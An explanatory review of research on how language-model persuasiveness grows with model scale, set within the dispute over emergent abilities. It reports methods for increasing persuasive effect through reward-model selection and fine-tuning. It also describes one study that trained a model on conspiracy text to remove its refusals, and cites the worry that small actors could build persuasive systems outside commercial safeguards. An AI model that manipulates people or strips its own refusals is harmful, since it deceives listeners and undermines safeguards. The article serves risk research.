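# How language model persuasiveness grows with scale, and what that says about gradual harm

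## What persuasion studies measure and why the growth curve matters

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, and it can write an argument for almost any position. Since 2023, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much such arguments change people's minds and whether bigger models are more persuasive. The interest comes partly from political science and marketing, which studied persuasion long before chatbots, and partly from AI safety. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) worried that a system able to talk to millions of people at once, without waiting for an idea to spread from person to person, could change mass opinion quickly and catch political institutions unprepared.

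The experiments that varied model size found slower growth than that fear suggests. Persuasiveness rose smoothly, by roughly the same number of points each time size grew by the same factor. This makes persuasion a useful test of whether we can predict the future size of a harm from its growth curve, when the harm is measurable in today's models and grows smoothly with model size. Few other feared effects of AI allow such a direct test. Researchers can measure persuasion in points, on real people, and can run the same test on models of very different sizes.

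### How a persuasion experiment works

The basic design is a randomized survey experiment. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) recruited 25,982 American adults online and gave each of them one of ten policy issues at random. Each person was also randomly assigned to read an argument of about 200 words by one of 24 language models (75% of people), an argument by a human (5%), or nothing (20%). Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later adapted this design, replacing most of the written messages with a live chat of two to ten turns and asking British participants for their views before and after it.

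An invented example shows the arithmetic. A thousand people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", where 0 is complete disagreement and 100 complete agreement. A coin toss sends about 500 of them to a chatbot with instructions to argue for the charge. The rest form the control group and talk to nobody. Both groups start at an average of 47. Afterwards the control group averages 48 and the chatbot group 56. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end:

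56 − 48 = 8 percentage points (pp).

The chatbot group rose by 9 points, but the control group rose by 1 without any persuader, perhaps because people answer a question a little differently the second time. Subtracting the control group's change gives an estimated effect of 8 points. This subtraction is valid because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the chatbot, including traits that nobody measured.

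An effect of 8pp is an average shift, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved 80 while the others did not move. The estimate is also noisy. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 is 30 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 12 points. Adjusting for people's initial views narrows the interval, but distinguishing two models whose effects differ by a point or two can still require a thousand people or more per model, which is why these studies are so large.

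The measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group does. A plain control group has no conversation, while an active control group has one on an unrelated topic, which removes any effect of chatting with a machine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), the control group instead read information cards that favoured one side. An effect measured this way is the model's advantage over one-sided reading material. It should be smaller than an effect measured against no conversation, so any graph that combines the two needs to state which comparison each result uses.

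The choice of issues also affects the results. Someone who already stands at 95 out of 100 can move only 5 points further, so both Hackenburg teams looked for issues on which average opinion was moderate (the 2025 team did this for its first set of ten). This is sensible for comparing models, but it means the results describe opinions with some room to move. Most measurements also come within minutes of the persuasion. When the 2025 team measured people's opinions again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

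### Attitudes, behaviour and manipulation

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, defines persuasion as a deliberate effort to shift someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour towards a position chosen beforehand. Burtell and Woodside's definition doesn't require intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, although Google didn't want it to convince anyone of that. The difference hardly arises in the experiments, because researchers tell the model what to argue for.

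The definition combines attitudes and behaviour, although one can change without the other. A person may agree more strongly with a congestion charge and still not vote, donate or take the bus. Most of the large experiments measure only agreement on a scale. Akbulut and colleagues also asked their 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India to make two decisions after the usual question about beliefs: whether to commit in principle and whether to commit money. These decisions are closer to real-world behaviour, though still some way from casting a vote or making a choice about a pension.

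Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. An agreement scale does not distinguish between them. A chatbot that cites a real traffic study and one that invents a study may both shift agreement by 8 percentage points, but the invented study also wrongs the listener. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, which is how far beliefs or behaviour change. They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a curve of efficacy against model size is no guide to how often models will manipulate.

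### What the growth curve says

Model scale means the size of a model, and researchers measure it in two ways. The number of parameters counts the adjustable values inside the model. Training compute counts the arithmetic operations that went into training it. For the openly available models in their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues' compute figures work out at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Llama 3 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, comes to

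6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Two models can be close on one measure and far apart on the other. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took nearly as much compute as a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, because Meta trained it on almost four times as much text. Neither measure covers post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant with a particular way of responding. Models of the same scale can differ greatly in their post-training.

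The pattern in the size experiments is log-linear growth. With E for the persuasive effect in percentage points and C for scale, here training compute,

E = a + b log₁₀(C).

The constant a sets the height of the line and has no useful meaning by itself. The slope b is the number of percentage points added by a tenfold increase in scale, since log₁₀(10C) is log₁₀(C) + 1. Suppose b is 2 and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has an effect of 8pp. The formula then gives 10pp at 10²⁵ operations and 12pp at 10²⁶. Doubling the scale adds 2 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.6pp.

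Growth of this kind has diminishing returns. In the example, the first 2 points take 9 × 10²⁴ extra operations and the next 2 take 9 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. The formula keeps rising without limit as compute increases, but the agreement scale ends at 100, and people's resistance to persuasion may limit gains well before that. Actual growth must therefore fall below the formula's curve eventually, though the formula can't be used to predict where.

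Slopes from different papers are not always directly comparable. In the 2025 conversation experiments, b was about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. The 2024 study measured size in parameters and used the natural logarithm. Multiplying its slope by 2.3 gives points per tenfold increase in parameters, which is still different from a tenfold increase in compute.

### Gradual and abrupt change: the dispute over emergent abilities

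Using such a line to predict the persuasiveness of future models assumes that the trend will continue. Growth is gradual here if larger models are about as persuasive as the trend among smaller ones suggests. A change is abrupt if the effect rises much more than expected from the earlier trend, over a short time or a small change in inputs. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether language models change abruptly as they grow, mostly with regard to abilities other than persuasion.

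Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same, but only at 68 billion. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, we could learn little about the dangers of future models by testing current ones.

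Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which on a graph looks like an ability switching on. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth slope. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

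Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide steady progress, but they thought this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Later work has tended to support them on this point. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four hard tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained on the two tests that they rescored with continuous measures. As loss fell further, though, scores rose gradually, which looks more like a change in slope than a sudden jump.

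Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer what seems the best reconciliation so far in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes the models split into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not, and the split persisted under a continuous measure of error. The share of models in the successful cluster changed smoothly with size. Nearly all researchers train only one model per size because of the cost, so they see a jump even when the odds of success are improving gradually. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple skills such as repeating a sequence also appeared suddenly within single training runs, at unpredictable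 moments but on average earlier in larger models. Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over.

As of November 2026, the dispute remains unresolved. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It adds that an aggregate measure can change smoothly even when a model gains individual skills suddenly, because it may gain them at different times. Evidence that jumps can be forecast is weak, because researchers found nearly all the proposed warning signs by looking back once they knew when a jump had happened.

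### Three conditions for a forecast

Persuasion starts from a fairly good position in this dispute. An average on a 0 to 100 scale gives credit for partial movement, so the trick with the five-digit sum does not apply to it. But a smooth curve is only part of what a forecast needs. To read the future size of a harm off measurements of today's models, three things should hold:

1. The measured effect grows smoothly with scale, across the whole range tested.
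2. The slope survives changes of method, such as a different way of training the model, another format or other listeners.
3. There is a known link from the measured effect to the harm.

The curve can settle only the first of these conditions, and even then an average over many issues and people could hide a sudden gain on a few of them. The condition on the slope is needed because scale is never the only thing that changes between generations of models. If b is 2 for written messages and 5 for conversations, or if a new kind of post-training makes every model 4 points more persuasive, a forecast from the old line will be wrong even though the line was accurate for the models and methods it was fitted to.

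The link to harm is the hardest to establish, partly because no ethics board would let researchers cause serious harm in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, which uses small stakes as a stand-in for large ones. Harm also depends on how many people a persuader reaches, how often, and whether they engage. It can depend on thresholds too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a score that rises with the logarithm of scale, as in the persuasion formula, and a test that reports only whether the score has passed a cutoff. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score rises smoothly. In a benchmark, that jump is an artefact of the scoring, but a referendum has a real cutoff. A campaign that moves the vote by one point more than its predecessor would change the outcome of a close referendum, but not of most others.

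## Experiments that vary model size

Several large studies in 2024 and 2025 compared the persuasiveness of smaller and larger models. All found that larger models are usually more persuasive, but they did not establish how fast persuasiveness grows among the most capable models or whether that growth is about to stop.

### Successive generations of Claude

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was an early attempt. The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, 56 in all. Five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for every claim. Three people per claim also wrote arguments, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Readers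 rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument in its favour, and rated the claim again. The persuasiveness score is the average increase in the rating. In total, 3,832 people took part.

Each model wrote arguments under four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, one told the model to act as an expert in rhetoric, one asked for logical reasoning, and one allowed it to make up facts and sources. Anthropic averaged the results over the four prompts. Three people rated each argument. If each model wrote one argument per prompt for each of the 56 claims, it received 56 × 4 × 3 = 672 ratings.

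Anthropic sorted the models into a compact class and a larger, more capable frontier class. Within both classes, each new generation scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Claude Instant 1.2 among the compact models, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than Claude 2 and Claude 1.3 among the frontier ones. The human arguments scored highest of all, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive, because the measure was coarse. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one step on a seven-point scale, which equals about 17 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

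Anthropic described the result as a scaling trend, but a comparison of generations can't isolate the effect of size. A developer may change the training text, network design, amount of computation and post-training all at once between generations. Anthropic also gave no parameter counts for the five models. Improving only the post-training from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, with size held fixed, could have produced the same results.

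As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This makes careless clicking an unlikely explanation for the results. But no group rated the same claims twice without reading anything in between, so we don't know how far ratings of a debatable claim would drift on a second asking. We also don't know how many readers raised their rating because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Both problems should affect all the models about equally, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their individual scores.

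### One message from each of 24 models

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in as little else as possible. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of a 2024 preprint, came much closer to this. The team tested 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon). A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, in most cases with a similar design and similar training text. The team started with versions trained only to predict text and gave each one the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good answers.

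The researchers added two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with whatever post-training their developers had given them. Both models' sizes are secret, so the main analysis assumes 300 billion parameters for each. This is deliberately low, as unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7 trillion.

The choice of instruction data could have affected the results, so the team ran a pilot with 2,325 people. They compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, three that they had tuned on different public datasets and one that Meta had tuned. The four did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. At that size, at least, the choice between ordinary ways of teaching a model to follow instructions seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is.

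Every model wrote three messages on each of ten issues, which makes 720 messages. The study had 25,982 participants, and the team split those who read an AI message equally among four classes of model size. Fourteen models of 7 billion parameters or fewer shared one quarter of these readers, about 350 each, while GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had about 2,400 each. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 1.7 points for a small model and 0.7 for a large one. The result for any single small model is therefore imprecise, and most of the information comes from the fitted line, which pools all the models.

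The average persuasive effect was 5.77pp. With N for the number of parameters, the fitted line has the form

E = a + 1.26 × ln(N).

The slope of 1.26 percentage points (pp) per unit of ln(parameters) means that a tenfold increase in parameters raises persuasiveness by about 2.9pp, and a doubling raises it by about 0.87pp. The slope's 95% confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.87, or 1.5 to 4.3pp per tenfold increase, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain by a factor of almost three.

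This slope is an average over ten issues, and its standard deviation across them was 0.87. A typical range is therefore about 0.4 to 2.1pp per unit of ln(N), or roughly 1 to 5pp per tenfold increase in model size. In the 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues contrasted affirmative action, where messages had a small effect and size helped little, with the privatization of veterans' healthcare, where both the effect and the gain from size were much larger. They pointed out that the gain from size might be similar on all issues as a proportion of the average effect. If so, increasing model size adds more percentage points on issues where messages are already more persuasive.

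After accounting for model size, persuasive effects varied more between individual messages (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) than between models (about 1 point). Someone who wants a persuasive leaflet may gain more by testing several drafts than by moving to a larger model, although the researchers did not test that.

Adding squared and cubed terms, which would let the log-linear line bend, did not significantly improve the fit. The slope also held up when Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for differences between model families, assumed a trillion parameters or more for the two commercial models, or left out the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages were often incoherent.

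Their best-known conclusion doesn't fit the line well. They describe the commercial models as barely more persuasive than models at least ten times smaller, and note that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo did not significantly beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. Yet on the fitted line, going from 7 to 300 billion parameters should add 1.26 × ln(300/7), or about 4.7pp, which is most of the average effect. Qwen1.5-7B may be an unusually good small model, or it may have scored high by chance, as one or two of the fourteen small models in the sample should. The other possibility is that the true curve flattens near the top, and much of the argument about a ceiling depends on whether it does.

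### The claim of an imminent ceiling

In the preprint, the team claimed an "imminent ceiling" on what further scaling could add to the persuasiveness of written messages. In the published version, they more cautiously describe an effective ceiling that we may soon reach. The log-linear fit supports neither claim, because it has no upper limit. The evidence for a ceiling comes from two further analyses. The team had not preregistered either one (committed to it before seeing the data), which raises the risk that the patterns arose by chance.

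In one analysis, the researchers examined why larger models were more persuasive. They gave each message a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and GPT-4 scored the whole set after agreeing with the human judgements 96% of the time. The team also measured length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and the share of moral and emotional words. Only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

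The team estimated that models with an average task completion score of 2 or less were entirely unpersuasive. Persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two commercial models had perfect scores. When the team added task completion to the main regression, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

A hypothetical example shows how this could make average persuasiveness rise with model size and then level off. Suppose every competent message moves its readers by 9 points and every failed one has no effect. If a small model writes competent messages 20% of the time, a medium one 60% and a large one 100%, their average effects are 1.8, 5.4 and 9 points. The small model's competent messages are as persuasive as the large model's, but the rising averages look like steady growth in persuasive skill.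 A still larger model can't exceed 100%, so its average is also 9 points.

If that is what happened, part of the curve measures how reliably a model can write an argument at all. The low end would also contain something like an emergent ability, since persuasive effect rises from nothing to a good deal with the modest increase in size that lets a model stay on topic.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Task completion is a very low bar. A dull paragraph and a brilliant one both get the perfect score of 3, so a model with that score could still write better arguments. Size and task completion also rise together in this sample, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects, and a coefficient can lose significance because its estimate has become less precise. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that neither was randomly assigned, so task completion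 may simply be correlated with some other trait that makes models persuasive. In the published version, they ask readers to treat the inference as tentative.

The other analysis compared different shapes of curve. One of them, the log-logistic, can be written as

y = A / (1 + (N₀/N)ᵏ),

where y is the average attitude of a model's readers and A, N₀ and k are constants to fit. As N grows, the fraction N₀/N goes to zero and y approaches A, so this curve does have a ceiling. It fitted better than the straight line on a log axis, but the size of the advantage depends on the yardstick. On the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that rewards close fit and penalizes extra parameters, the log-logistic curve led by about 9 units, which many statisticians would call substantial. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes its one extra parameter more heavily, it led by only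 1.5. When the team predicted each model's result from the other 23, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the line.

These curves fit almost equally well but predict very different results for larger models. Under the log-logistic curve, messages from a 3-trillion-parameter model would be less than 1pp more persuasive than those from a 300-billion-parameter model, and messages from a 30-trillion-parameter model would be 1.25pp more persuasive than that same baseline. Under a power law, another common shape, which fitted slightly worse than the line, the gain could be as much as 5pp. If GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have 1.7 trillion parameters, the case for the log-logistic curve is stronger, because the same results then correspond to larger models. Growth seems to slow near the top of the tested range, but there is too little data there to show that it stops.

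It is unclear how much of the slope comes from small models that failed the task. The published check dropped only Pythia-70M, but 14 of the 24 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so dropping one is not enough to answer the question. A better test would refit the line to only the models that reliably wrote competent messages, and the conversation experiments allow a rough version of this.

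### Size in live conversation

The second large scaling study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Across three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 distinct accounts. The first number is often described as the number of participants, but some people took part in more than one experiment.

For the question of scale they used 17 models without any special training in persuasion, which fall into two groups. The first consists of openly available models that the team post-trained in the same way, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The second consists of models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which OpenAI, xAI and other developers had post-trained by their own, mostly undisclosed methods. The first group gives the cleaner test of size. Ten of its models took part in the first experiment,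 with these results:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 | 25.9 | 1.68 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 | 57.6 | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 168 | 5.44 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14 | 336 | 4.89 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 720 | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 | 768 | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5 | 72 | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 6,300 | 7.95 |
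| Llama 3 | 405 | 36,450 | 8.70 |

Most of these estimates have a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way, so the small reversals in the last column may be noise, but the overall rise is clear. Across all models and all three experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the models with identical post-training, the gain was 1.83pp (1.42 to 2.25).

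The table also shows that the effect grows faster with compute among smaller models. From the smallest Qwen model to the one with 7 billion parameters, the effect rose by 4.2 points while compute rose 23-fold, or about 3.1 points per tenfold increase. From there to Llama 3 405B, it rose by 3.3 points while compute rose 217-fold, or 1.4 points per tenfold increase. The smallest model's effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Perhaps it failed to stay coherent over a conversation, as the weakest models did over a 200-word message, but an average effect cannot confirm that.

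An unweighted line through the ten results has a slope of about 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. Without the three models below 7 billion parameters, the slope is about 1.6. The weakest models therefore account for roughly a quarter of the slope, which makes the full line somewhat too steep as a guide to larger models. Still, in conversation, models well past basic competence kept getting more persuasive, which counts against the idea that task completion explains the whole increase.

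Hackenburg and colleagues tested for curvature by fitting a flexible curve alongside the straight line. Among the models with identical post-training, the curve was somewhat better at predicting results left out of the fit, but the difference was less than two standard errors, and the researchers kept the straight line. Across all models, the two did about equally well.

### When developers do the post-training

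Scale predicted persuasiveness much less well in the second group, the models that developers had post-trained themselves. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of only 0.32pp (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76pp, compared with 10.51pp for GPT-4.5, which used an estimated five times as much training compute, and 9.05pp for Grok-3, which used an estimated twelve times as much. In another of the experiments, GPT-3.5 was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it used perhaps a fifteenth of the compute.

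The slope of 0.32 is too uncertain to show that size stops mattering at the frontier. Its interval includes zero, but also the slopes of 1.59 and 1.83 from the other analyses. It is based on only a handful of models, most of them within a fairly narrow range of scale. Their compute figures are also outside estimates. The figure for GPT-4.5, for example, is an estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, based on what industry insiders said. Random errors in compute estimates tend to flatten the fitted line, which may be part of the reason the slope is so low.

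Post-training probably explains most of it. Alibaba's own chat version of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 had an effect of 8.68pp, against 6.26pp for the version that the research team post-trained, although both had the same training compute. That 2.4-point gap is larger than the average gain from a tenfold increase in scale. When developers vary post-training along with size, such differences can hide a slope of 1 or 2 points or create the appearance of one. The slope in the first group is therefore the better estimate of the effect of size alone. But hardly anyone talks to a model that academics have tuned on 100,000 ordinary conversations, and for the products people do use, the relation between compute and persuasion is uncertain.

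### Why the two slopes are hard to compare

The single-message study found about 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the conversation study 1.59 per tenfold increase in training compute. It would be a mistake to conclude that size matters less in conversation. How one slope converts into the other depends on what happens to the amount of training text:

- If a developer multiplies the parameters by ten and keeps the training text the same, compute also rises tenfold. A slope of 2.9 per tenfold increase in parameters is then 2.9 per tenfold increase in compute.
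- If the developer multiplies the text by ten as well, compute rises a hundredfold. The same 2.9 points are now spread over two tenfold steps, which makes 1.45 for each.

Real models fall between these cases and sometimes outside them, so no single factor converts one slope into the other.

The ten conversation results can be plotted against parameter count instead, since the developers published both numbers. An unweighted line through them rises by about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, almost the same as in the single-message study. The agreement may be partly luck, because one study used American readers and the other British chat partners, and the issues and most of the models were different. The interval around the single-message slope is also wide enough to include almost any plausible value. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale could increase persuasiveness more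 in conversation than in static messages, which may be true, but this comparison provides no evidence for it.

### Conversation against a single message

Conversations were more persuasive than single messages. In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1pp, and a conversation with it added 2.94pp. GPT-4.5's message had an effect of 6.9pp, and a conversation added 3.60pp. Hackenburg and colleagues give these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 points on a base of 6.1 is closer to 48%. Switching from a message to a conversation added about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would on the pooled slope, which is 2 × 1.59 = 3.2 points.

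The comparison does not show why conversation works better. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, and over several turns a model can make more claims as well as answer objections. Some of the advantage may come from the amount of material. A fair test of conversation itself would compare it with a written text of the same length.

The advantage of conversation over a static message also faded. The team asked participants for their views again a month after the first experiment. Among those who returned, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on the first set of issues had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17pp, so 36% of it remained. The effect of the static message had fallen by about half, from 6.05 to 3.00pp. The two effects were then nearly equal, although the uncertainty is large enough that either could have been larger by a point or two. On a second,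 much broader set of issues, the conversation effect fell from 8.99 to 3.75pp, which gives the upper figure of 42%.

An effect of 3 points after a month is substantial for a single exposure. But the scaling curves all describe attitudes measured immediately after exposure, and the follow-up covered only GPT-4o, so we have no measurement of how lasting change grows with scale. If the effects of all models fade in the same proportion, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 0.6 points to the effect that remains after a month. It would add less if the extra effect of a larger model fades faster, as the extra effect of conversation seems to have done.

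### Newer models

The newest models in the conversation study date from the first half of 2025. Researchers have since tested later models, but without a measure of size. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments about the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, with 19,145 participants. In August 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. In November they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

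The models ranked in nearly the same order in both experiments. A Claude model had the largest average effect, the Google and OpenAI models came in the middle, and Grok 4 was at or near the bottom. In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These numbers are larger than those from the earlier studies but can't be plotted on the same graph, because Chen and colleagues reduced a five-point scale to support or no support. On that measure, someone who goes from mild opposition to mild support counts fully, even though they may have moved only 10 or 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and someone who goes from fierce to mild opposition doesn't count.

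They conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The evidence is suggestive at best, since neither experiment included an older language model for comparison. Grok 4 can serve as a rough baseline because it took part in both. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points in August to 6.0 in November, and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9. OpenAI's model went from 1 point behind to 3.8 ahead. All three changes are in the expected direction, but each has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The experiments are also harder to compare because in August the chatbots argued only against a higher minimum wage, whatever the participant thought of it, while in November they always argued against the participant's own view.

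Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of scale because, as in Anthropic's first study, the developers have not disclosed these models' sizes and changed much else between versions. Of the models in these studies with even an estimate of training compute, the largest are still GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were tested on British participants in the spring of 2025.

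## Training and prompting a model to persuade

Most of the models in the size comparisons were not trained specifically to persuade. In the 2025 conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without making them bigger, by training them on earlier conversations and varying their instructions. Some of these changes raised persuasiveness by more points than a tenfold increase in compute would, so a forecast based on compute alone can substantially underestimate how persuasive a model will be.

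### Fine-tuning and the reward model

The team used ratings from the first of the three experiments to identify which conversations had shifted people's views. They then used this record for persuasion post-training, which means training a model further, or selecting among its candidate replies, specifically to change people's minds.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The team trained two open Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations.

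The other method leaves the persuading model as it is and adds a reward model. This is a second model that predicts how well a reply will do, here how far it will move the listener. The team made theirs by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, not only the most successful ones. Each turn of a new conversation then went like this:

1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model drafts 12 replies (20 in the third experiment).
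3. The reward model scores each draft for how persuasive it is likely to be at this point in the conversation.
4. The participant receives the draft with the highest score and never sees the others.

The team tested both Llama models with neither method, with each one alone, and with both together:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B (pp) | Llama 3.1 405B (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No persuasion post-training | 5.93 | 7.64 |
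| Fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Fine-tuning and reward model | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points (pp; 95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26pp, which was not statistically significant (−0.17 to 0.69).

Imitating successful conversations may have helped so little partly because success is a noisy measure of how persuasive the replies were. Some listeners shift their views a lot because they didn't care much about the issue to begin with, and a model learns nothing useful by copying those conversations. Fine-tuning also showed the models only successes, while the reward model could learn what separates replies that work from replies that don't.

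The small Llama gained the most from persuasion post-training. In the study's preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that its persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times as much training compute. Without persuasion post-training, the large Llama was only 1.7 points more persuasive than the small one, though it also used about 50 times as much compute.

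Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't quite show it, because the small Llama wrote the drafts and a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose among them. Running the whole system on a laptop would also require a small reward model, and the team didn't test whether one predicts as well as GPT-4o. The builders would also need tens of thousands of conversations with ratings before and after, which are expensive to collect.

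Commercial models gained less from the reward model, which made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08pp) and added 0.80pp in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63pp, on top of about 9.8pp. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's drafts are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think their method understates what selection can do, because all the drafts at each turn followed the same instructions. Choosing among drafts written under different instructions might work better.

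### A conflicting result on fine-tuning

A smaller experiment from October 2026 found nearly the reverse. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, mainly to overcome its remaining tendency to refuse requests for persuasive writing. They then fine-tuned it on the claims and arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Here the answers were two arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved its reader much further.

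The team had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Each person read texts from one of the three stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. Preference optimization added another 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

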